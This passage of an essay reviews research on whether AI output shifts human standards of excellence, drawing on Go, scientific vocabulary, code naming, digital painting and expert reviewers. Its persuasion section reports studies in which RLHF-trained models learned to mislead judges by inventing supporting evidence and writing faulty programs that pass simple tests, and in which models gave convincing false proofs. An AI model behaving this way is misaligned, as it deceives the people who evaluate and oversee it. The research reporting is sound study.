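Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed six earlier studies, including the music experiments, and found that the better options were recovering in every one. He explains that a worse option can keep its lead only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose A over B on their own, but by chance 95 per cent of the first group chose A. If social influence moves the next group halfway from 15 per cent to 95 per cent, 55 per cent of them will choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall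 share falls to 75 per cent, and later groups will choose it even less often.

One of the studies was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Participants judged the length of lines after hearing others, who were working for Asch, all give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent when one other person had answered correctly. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option won in every trial.

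His results give good reason to doubt that a head start alone would permanently change a canon. But an AI mathematician would also keep publishing. In the model of the canon, if the AI stopped publishing after moving the canon, people's pull of 0.2 towards h would halve the canon's distance from h about every 34 periods. As long as the AI keeps writing half of the new work, the canon stays five sixths of the way from h to the AI's style.

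Van de Rijt's argument also assumes that people can easily find the less popular option and that popularity doesn't make an option more useful. Both assumptions are doubtful in mathematics, where people have little time to read and a theory is more useful when more colleagues know it. He defines the better option as the one that at least half of people would choose without the crowd's influence. If years of exposure and teaching raised the share who would independently choose A from 15 to 60 per cent, A would become the better option by this definition, and self-correction would favour it.

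### The lock-in hypothesis

An AI could also narrow a community's views without having any style of its own. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people estimating an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and consults an AI that combines everyone's current estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

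Suppose a group has N members, one of them an AI and the rest people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, the group converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the group is certain not to converge on the truth, and in the simulations it became confident in a false answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to prevent the group from converging on the truth.

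Large communities may still avoid lock-in because, according to Qiu and colleagues, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If an AI gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

The researchers also simulated the process in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all played by the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, held opinions on a contested question from Reddit. They consulted a supposed expert, played by the same model, whose views came from the agents. On all four questions tested, opinions converged near one extreme. The simulation shows that the loop can work this way, but not how strong it is among people, because the researchers set how much the agents trusted the expert and language models may not change their minds as people do.

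The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations by 167,062 users, involving models from 2023 and early 2024. Over the year, the range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages narrowed for GPT-4 but widened for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, diversity turned downward after each of three switches to a new model version. In a separate analysis of the most active users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers aren't certain what caused the drops.

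*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a broader version of the loop, in which people's preferences also determine which AI systems thrive. In mathematics, a small bias in the community's taste could therefore grow even if the AI only reflected what mathematicians told it. But depth has no true value that the community could get wrong, so lock-in would mean losing alternatives, and no later measurement would reveal a mistake. Qiu and colleagues suggest that science could follow a path favoured by language models if both authors and reviewers relied on these models. They also name forces that could prevent this, including human fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data.

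### When AIs are also the readers

Until recently, canons changed only through people. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this dependence on people has kept culture roughly compatible with human interests. Ideas that helped people often spread further, and those that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when the community failed. AI could weaken these checks because it can create, spread and select culture without people. It might favour ideas that are easy for AIs to understand and pass on, and culture could change too quickly for people to learn which changes are harmful.

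A style of proof that no person can learn has little chance of entering the mathematical canon if only people carry it on. AIs that study and write mathematics would remove this limit, which is one of the main limits on imitation. Proofs thousands of pages long could then become models for later work even though no human had ever followed one.

Human mathematics might still do well by its own standards. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. Human mathematicians might similarly write better papers than ever with AI help, but have little say in what counts as deep in their field.

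This scenario is conjectural and relies heavily on historical analogies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* also recognises that people can deliberately guide culture through education and criticism. In mathematics, teachers, editors and referees do most of this work, and they can correct a distorted canon only if they haven't learned their own taste from it.

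## Do practitioners take up what AI produces?

An AI's style can enter a canon only if people take it up, and researchers have now measured uptake in several practices. Most of them recorded what people do, such as which moves they play, which words they use and how they name things in their code. This is some evidence of what people count as excellent, since people tend to do what they think is good. But a Go player may copy a move she finds ugly because it wins, and a painter may admire a picture he would never imitate. To show that a standard has changed, researchers need people's judgments of quality, ideally of the same work at different times.

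### Where results can test the new way

Go has the longest record. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's best move. By this measure, the quality of play changed little from 1950 until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose sharply.

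After 2016, players also tended to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their records. The gap in quality between new and familiar moves also shrank. Before strong programs arrived, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only 0.09 points lower.

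Players did copy the programs. According to *PGD* (2022), a paper on a large database of professional games, agreement with AI's preferred moves grew steeply after 2016, mostly in the first 50 moves. But memorisation can't explain all of the improvement. About 60 per cent of the moves that Shin and colleagues examined differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and players could have memorised little of this stretch, because 99 per cent of games already differed from every earlier game by move 21.

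KataGo's estimates are predictions about who will win a game of Go, and the program's own victories are good evidence that it predicts well. Using it to measure quality is therefore not circular, as it would be if its estimates were only a matter of taste.

Over a longer period, the change looks smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, compared the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. Openings were least varied in 2012, four years before Lee Sedol's defeat, and became moderately more varied when the strong programs arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. In the early 1930s, by contrast, young professionals had transformed the opening.

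Beheim's results are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, because a game can start with two standard moves and still become new at the eighth. An AI also has little to change where it agrees with established practice, and Beheim points out that programs that learned without any human games arrived at many of the openings people already used.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call tension, which is roughly how far the unsettled areas across the whole board depend on one another, so that a single move affects several of them. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose towards the level of the strong programs. Better players' games generally have less tension than beginners' games, so a general rise in skill wouldn't explain this. However, the increase began around 2008. Cerioli and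 colleagues note that an earlier generation of Go programs appeared at about that time, but those programs could not yet beat top professionals. Anyone who compared only average tension before and after 2016 would credit AlphaGo with a change that had already begun.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can randomly assign who encounters the machine. Brinkmann and colleagues tested their three conditions for lasting influence, mentioned earlier in the discussion of canons, on 1,155 people. Participants collected rewards as they moved through a network of linked nodes. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach links worth 400 points, which people rarely do because they dislike losses.

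The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, programs that had learned the best strategy took three of the eight places in the first generation. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a program. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed groups, people in every later generation learned it, although only the first generation had included programs. In the other six, it spread for a time and then died out. Many of the learners could also explain the strategy in writing, so they weren't only repeating moves.

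This experiment is the best causal evidence that people can take up a machine's discovery and pass it on. The result also depends heavily on a fixed standard of success, which the researchers defined as points. Players could see one another's scores, and 87 per cent of them chose to learn from the highest scorer. Because the standard was fixed, the experiment could change what people did but not what counted as doing well.

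Brinkmann and colleagues also found in simulations that the better strategy neither spread nor lasted when rewards were very noisy or when learners were bad at telling strong performers from weak ones. Mathematicians have no score for depth, so a style of proof might catch on for reasons other than its quality.

### Words and names

The vocabulary of science has changed quickly, even though writers have no score for whether "delve" is better than "explore". Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak analysed 1.19 million papers published from 2017 to 2025 in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). They tracked 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential". Kobak and an earlier team had identified these words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) because their use in abstracts had jumped in 2024.

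The method starts from each word's trend between 2018 and 2022. By that trend, 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained the word "these", but 50 per cent did. If AI put "these" into every abstract it edited, it edited (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 25 per cent of them, and more if it sometimes left the word out. Combining many words gives a much higher estimate. By the end of 2025, 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

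These figures measure how much scientific prose passes through AI. They don't show that scientists have come to admire the result, since an author can paste a paragraph into a chatbot without adopting its vocabulary. If some scientists have started to use that vocabulary in their own writing, the method counts this as AI editing too, though Holzwarth and colleagues think the effect is small. They also estimate that in 2025 AI helped with 72 per cent of papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, and with 37 per cent from countries where most are. Many authors may be using AI to meet a standard of English that journals already had.

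Unscripted speech is a better test than writing, because speakers can't paste in AI text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of spontaneous talk from podcasts, in data that now run to April 2026. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a group of words it doesn't favour, weighted so that the group's combined use matched the favoured word's use before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above its comparison group between 13 and 18 months after the release. It then fell to 15 per cent below the group over the last six months of data, while use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

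Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

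That final choice is close to a verdict, and it suggests that a short exposure can shift people's preferences even when they are given no reason to change them. But the experiment lasted a single session, and few people care whether a mug is called a cup. A mathematician's view of what makes a proof deep rests on years of training and might be much harder to change.

Use of "delve" later fell. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also used it less, so the two explanations are hard to separate. If speakers did turn against it, a word that had sounded sophisticated came to sound careless, and the community's standard moved away from the AI's style. But people can only resist a habit they have noticed, and "meticulous" attracted less attention than "delve".

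Programmers' naming habits have changed in a similar way. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 22,074 public code repositories that accompany research papers. AI models tend to write names in snake_case, which joins lower-case words with underscores, as in max_length. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of Python functions with such names rose from 40.7 to 49.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends they found began before AI assistants spread, but think it likely that AI accelerated them.

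*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) looked at variety in naming rather than a single style, comparing projects created since 2015 in six programming languages. Over the same period of about two and a half years, the average difference in naming style between new Python projects fell by 19.7 per cent. Variety also fell recently in the other five languages, though by different amounts and at different times. But even after shared AI assistants arrived, programmers who had worked together named things more alike than programmers with no close connection in five of the six languages.

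Tamura and Tsugawa also compared projects whose records mention an AI tool with projects whose records don't. The projects that mention one used longer names in all six languages and followed each language's usual naming pattern more closely. In Java, where most programmers write maxLength rather than max_length, 85.6 per cent of function names in these projects took that form, compared with 77.8 per cent in the others. AI may therefore be strengthening each community's existing convention more than spreading one of its own. This is only an association, because a programmer can use AI without mentioning it, or mention it for some other reason.

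Neither team asked programmers which names they considered good, so the names alone cannot show whether the standard changed. Java programmers may always have thought that code should follow the usual pattern, in which case AI has made it easier to meet an unchanged standard. Or they may now reject unusual names that they used to accept, which would mean the standard has become stricter.

### What scientists choose to study

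In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods and found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Most of these predate chatbots and used older kinds of machine learning.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and compared how widely samples of them spread. The AI papers covered a range 4.63 per cent narrower than the others. This is probably because AI methods work best where data are plentiful,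 so scientists who use them gather on those topics. A topic's funding or earlier impact made little difference.

The measurement compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so it is more limited than the abstract's claim that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers made up less than 1 per cent of the total and could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by nearly 5 per cent.

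Citations are a kind of judgment, but here they don't show that standards have changed. Other scientists may cite AI papers more because the papers better meet criteria they already held. The scientists who adopt AI may also have been more able to begin with. Hao and colleagues compared people at similar points early in their careers and still found an advantage for those who adopted AI, which makes a difference in ability a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

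The rewards could still affect standards later. If young scientists see that AI methods lead to early promotion, more of them will choose topics with plentiful data, and the next generation of referees will come disproportionately from those topics. Hao and colleagues did not test whether this has happened.

### What players and painters say they admire

Go players used to study by reviewing top players' tournament games and discussing them with one another. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how they came to learn from AI programs instead. Go's canon has therefore changed, though its families of openings are mostly the same.

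Professional Go players play AI's openings because those openings win, though some of the players find them dull. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that professionals now train to reproduce AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them, and that players disagree about whether this has taken the creativity out of the game. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive.

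Digital Watch also reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, matches AI's choices more than 37 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of imitation than it may seem, because about 40 per cent of the professional moves since 1950 that Shin and colleagues examined, all from the first 60 moves of a game, matched KataGo's first choice. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of move.

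After a series of games against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo said that copying its moves had led to heavy fighting and easy losses. He concluded, in remarks quoted by the website Live in the Future, that it was "far more important to build the board according to my own style". He was still defending personal style by its results. How much elegance should matter remains up to the players. Beheim notes that the programs recommend moves without regard to elegance or excitement, because winning is their only objective.

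Painters have no final score. For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), Meng, Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, starting with 17 and ending with 13. In 2022, when AI pictures were spreading across social media, most of the painters were hostile and one called the pictures "shallow, soulless", but within two years their answers had reversed.

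| Average agreement, from 0 to 10 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am positive about using AI in creative work | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 |
| AI can reproduce some aspects of artistic style | 0.33 | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| AI may make artworks more alike | 7.40 | 5.13 | 2.57 |

Hostile painters dropping out doesn't explain the reversal. Fifteen people answered in 2022, and two of them had left by 2024. Even if those two had both scored zero on the first question in 2022, the other 13 would have averaged less than 1.4 that year. The painters' agreement that the copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying rose from 7.82 in 2021 to 9.57 in 2024, so they hadn't become more relaxed about everything.

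This study comes closer than the others to recording a change in judgement, because Meng and colleagues asked the same people the same questions. But AI image generators improved enormously between 2022 and 2024, so a painter whose taste stayed the same could have condemned the pictures from 2022 and praised those from 2024. The painters also faced pressure from other painters, and some described adopting AI reluctantly to keep up. To separate a change in taste from a change in the pictures, researchers would have to show the painters the 2022 pictures again.

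The painters became less worried about sameness, perhaps because they learned that AI leaves room for individual style, or perhaps because they saw so many similar pictures that they stopped noticing the similarity. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because the painters' answers would look the same in either case, and it had so few painters and no comparison group.

### Better, or only more common

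Researchers have no second culture without AI to use as a control group, because KataGo became available to professional players everywhere and ChatGPT reached more than 100 million people within two months. The substitutes they use each have a weakness. Holzwarth and colleagues extend an earlier trend, but trends can change for reasons other than AI. In Go, for example, variety had already declined as players moved from many small communities into a few large ones. Hao and colleagues compare scientists who use AI with scientists who don't, but the non-users read the same journals and may have absorbed the same habits. If AI had changed everyone's taste equally, this comparison would not detect the change.

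People also adopt new methods because they are better, which is the most natural explanation for much of the change in Go. *go lives*, by Lantz, includes an account of casual online games in which the program FineArt gives professionals a two-stone head start and still wins about 90 per cent of the time. A professional who saw such results in 1990 would have had good reason, by the standards of the time, to study how the program plays. Adopting its moves is then success under the old standard. The standard itself changes only if players also start to rank beauty, originality and winning differently, and the move records don't contain that information.

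Even an anchored criterion, such as winning at Go, doesn't always determine what people do. Beheim describes an eighth move in one Go opening that became increasingly popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, singled it out as poor. Professionals soon stopped playing it. They trusted his judgment over the move's record, and players might trust a program in the same way. In Go, at least, anyone who doubts the advice can play the move and see how often it wins.

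Programming has partial checks of this kind. If AI assistants make names longer, researchers could test whether this helps by timing programmers as they look for faults in code with long and short names. There is much less to test in a painting or the style of an abstract. Sales, citations and prizes all depend on people who may have learned from the AI's work, so a high rating could mean that the work is better or that its audience's standards have changed. Earlier ratings of the same works, or ratings by people who have seen little AI work, would help to distinguish these explanations, but none of these studies of open criteria collected them.

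## How AI work changes human judges

Even the same judges can come to rate the same kind of work differently, for several reasons. Suppose a referee usually gives papers of a certain quality 6 out of 10, spends a year reading AI-written papers, and then gives papers of the same quality 8. Her scale may have shifted, so she marks everything more generously. The AI's arguments may have persuaded her that weak work is good. She may rely on a sign of quality, such as careful prose, that has become less reliable. Or she may have come to depend on AI to check papers and lost some of her own skill.

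AI work can change a judge's decisions without changing her standard. If she adds two points to every mark, she still ranks papers in the same order. If she accepts a wrong proof because she believes it is correct, she still wants correct proofs. Her standard has changed only if she would rank papers differently with the same information and the same ability to use it.

### Shifts in the scale

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from a published paper close to their field. The human-written idea was the same both times, though the researchers didn't know it would be repeated. They scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and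 clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

On average, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second round. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight, so the increase is not statistically significant (P = 0.121). Individual marks moved much more than the average. Test-retest reliability, which would be 1 if everyone gave the same mark twice, was about 0.59. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one researcher's mark must move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that the researcher's opinion has changed.

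They also estimated how much each of the eight qualities counted towards the overall mark, and found no significant change. This result matters more for influence over a standard, because the AI in the five-paper illustration gained when judges put more weight on power. A general rise in marks would have helped every author equally. But three weeks and a dozen AI ideas may be too little exposure to change anyone's priorities.

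Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and had it choose new ideas from the same pool. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the human-written idea, which hadn't changed, gained 0.44. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, the AI ideas' gain became a loss of 0.16, which was not significant either (P = 0.611). The corrected estimate is noisy because it relies on one repeated idea per person. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45, so the tuning may still have helped.

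The study shows that scientists' ratings are unstable, but it can't show that AI caused the drift, because every participant read AI ideas and there was no unexposed group. The ratings may have changed because participants got used to the rating form or read something new in the meantime. In a side group of 24 people who rated the same seven ideas twice, marks rose by only 0.13 points, which was also not significant. This is some evidence that familiarity with the form didn't cause the drift, but these people had read AI ideas too.

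Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the AI ideas may have changed what participants compared the human-written idea with. Participants rated the human-written ideas well above the AI ones, so reading several weaker AI ideas could have made the human-written one look better. If so, this would have raised their opinion of human work, the opposite of a drift towards the AI's style.

### Persuasion

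The evidence that AI can persuade judges to accept bad work is firmer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied training on human feedback or an imitation of it. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Paid judges then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program.

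Training made the models more convincing but hardly any more correct. People accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 per cent after it. With a different reward, based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, the figure rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model, whose reward depended on passing two simple tests, wrote faulty programs that also passed the simple tests people tried.

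Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. But the models were small and are now old, and their judges were rushed. Experts with more time do better. In *IMProofBench* (2025), that year's models rarely reported being stuck on research-level problems. They instead gave convincing but incorrect proofs, and the expert graders found the errors. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), human graders gave zero to "proofs" of a false statement, while nearly every AI judge gave them 0.9 or above.

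Expertise doesn't always protect people from wrong AI advice, though. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies of doctors who work with AI. In one trial, a model's wrong advice misled even physicians who had been trained to use AI. In other experiments, people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single studies or weak designs, so it doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

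A newer experiment suggests that an AI's past successes can increase its influence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares AI and human advisers who tried to change people's answers. A helpful track record made the AI advisers more persuasive but not the human ones. True claims were more persuasive than false ones, most clearly when the adviser was human. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', which may explain part of the difference.

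An AI mathematician's track record would consist mostly of correct proofs. That is a good reason to trust its next proof, but a much weaker reason to trust its opinion that a theorem is deep. If referees trusted its opinions because they trusted its proofs, the AI could influence an open criterion (depth) through its success on an anchored one (correctness).

Unlike a change of standard, persuasion about a fact should be reversible with better information. The people who accepted wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment wanted correct ones, and would presumably have withdrawn their approval if someone had shown them the answer key. Referees have no answer key for depth, and a paper they overrate could enter the canon before anyone discovers the mistake. Students would then learn what depth means from that paper.

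### Signs that stop working

Referees can't check everything, so they rely partly on signs that usually accompany good work. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and fluent writing could hide factual errors. The evaluators also reported feeling mentally overwhelmed, which may have made them rely more on these signs.

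Polished prose can stop being a sign of a strong paper, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40 per cent of submitted papers are strong, and before AI, authors polish 80 per cent of the strong papers and 30 per cent of the weak ones. Half of all papers are then polished, and 32 per cent are both polished and strong, so a polished paper has a 64 per cent chance of being strong. Now suppose AI makes polishing easy, and authors polish 85 per cent of strong papers and 95 per cent of weak ones. The chance that a polished paper is strong falls to 37 per cent, while the chance for an unpolished paper is 67 per cent. Polish has become slight evidence that a paper is weak, although nobody's idea of a strong paper has changed.

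*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a study of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The researchers used word patterns to identify abstracts that AI had probably helped to write, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. They then checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published when they had no signs of AI use, but less likely when they were AI-assisted. The same reversal occurred for promotional language.

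Publication is an imperfect measure of merit because it depends on the judges whose signs of quality are in question. Referees might have disliked prose that sounded like AI and marked down good papers for it. Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the analysis with reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference and found the same pattern, but those scores have the same weakness. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't shown AI caused the reversal. Authors with weaker papers may have been more likely to use AI.

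The results also suggest that reviewers weren't easily fooled. If they had still treated complex prose as a sign of merit, complex AI-assisted papers should have done well in review. Reviewers presumably noticed other faults or had learned to distrust the style. The bigger problem may be the demand on reviewers' time. Authors who adopted AI posted roughly 36 to 60 per cent more papers, depending on the archive, so reviewers have more to read and one less way to sort it quickly.

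Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may respond by relying more on an author's reputation and university. This could change the standard itself, because an editor who starts by using reputation as a shortcut may eventually reject good papers by unknown authors without looking for their merits, and younger editors may learn to do the same. The researchers didn't test whether this has happened. They did find that authors who adopted AI cited more books, more recent papers and slightly less-cited work, so AI may also help judges find work outside the usual canon.

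### Loss of skill

The main evidence that experts lose skill by depending on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and in the three months after.

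The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The figures cover 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had already performed more than 2,000. According to Fortune (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's researchers, called the result a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

The study's design doesn't rule out other causes. The two groups of patients differed, and Zhou notes that it isn't clear whether everyone in the later group was assigned at random to an examination without AI. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

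A later Norwegian trial did not find a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the doctors' use of an AI tool. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
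|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and the trial's measure excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, small adenomas made up most of what AI helped doctors find, so the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill at spotting the smallest ones.

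Learning with AI may help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied only six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, but found that those who had trained with an AI tool later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without one. Overall, a lasting loss of skill is possible but not established.

Even a clear loss of skill among these doctors would be weak evidence about taste. Finding adenomas has an anchored criterion, because a laboratory can examine the tissue. A doctor who misses one still wants to find it, and someone can show her what she missed. A referee who let AI assess the depth of papers for ten years might also become worse at judging it herself. But nobody could measure her decline as directly, and if most of her colleagues had also relied on AI, they might not notice it.

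### Expert and public taste

Fiction and pictures have few anchored criteria, so they come closer to the problem of depth. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by AI models with passages by writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, all imitating celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 other college-educated readers chose between passages without knowing who had written them.

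When the AI worked from written instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human prose. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which in this study means they chose the AI passage roughly a quarter of the time. The general readers chose the AI passage slightly more often than not. The researchers then trained a separate version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The trained writers now chose the AI passage for quality 58 per cent of the time (an odds ratio of 1.87), and the general readers 70 per cent.

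As with the Chinese digital painters, the work itself had changed, so this reversal doesn't show a change of taste. The extra training removed habits, such as heavy use of clichés, that had accounted for part of the writers' dislike. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, which suggests that they shared a standard.

The difference between the two groups of readers still shows how much can depend on who judges. The experiment can't show how either group would respond to years of reading AI fiction. Its texts were also imitations of admired authors, so it tested whether AI could meet an existing standard, not whether readers would accept a new one.

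People's opinions about AI may do little to stop it from influencing their taste. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell 26 AI-generated pictures from 24 human-made ones. Participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after the researchers allowed for how human the picture looked to others and how often each person answered "human". The association was almost the same for AI-generated and human-made pictures.

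In one test, 47 per cent of the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI-generated work as their favourite, and 80 per cent of those believed that a person had made it. A community that rejects AI art in principle could therefore still learn part of its taste from it. The test does not establish that this happens, since it was run only once and its participants were self-selected readers of one blog.

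The association also doesn't show which judgment came first. People may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their own liking as evidence of a human maker. In the test, participants named their favourite after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of guessing that the poet was human. The order of the questions is therefore less likely to explain the result, but people could have privately guessed who wrote a poem while reading it.

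### An experiment that could isolate a change in standards

Researchers have shown that AI can persuade hurried judges to accept wrong answers, and that polished prose has become a poor sign of a good paper. AI could also plausibly shift judges' scales or cause a lasting loss of skill, but the evidence is too weak or mixed to establish either. No study here shows that exposure to AI work changed what experts count as excellent.

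An experiment could test whether reading AI work changes judges' standards by randomly assigning judges to three groups for a year. One group would read mostly AI-written papers in a recognisable style, such as long, exhaustive proofs. Another would read human papers on the same topics, and a third would read human papers in the AI's style, to separate the effect of the style from that of other features of AI work. Before and after the year, every judge would compare the same pairs of unfamiliar papers, one in the AI's style and one in another. The test uses pairs because a judge who has only become more generous will still choose the same paper from each pair.

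The researchers would also need to rule out the other effects. They could tell judges that a proof checker had verified every paper, describe what each result was useful for, have one editor rewrite all the prose, and hide who wrote each paper. A separate test with planted errors would show whether any judges had lost skill. If the group that read AI papers then chose the AI's style more often than the group that read ordinary human papers, the best explanation would be a change in standards. Finally, the judges could review their earlier choices and say whether the reasons they had then supported the change.

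Random assignment of this kind is feasible, at least for short periods. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a person, then randomly assigned them a partner. A five-minute conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally asked for a person. Because assignment was random, the result can't be explained by people who already liked AI seeking it out. But a standard of excellence may be much harder to change than a preference for a conversation partner.

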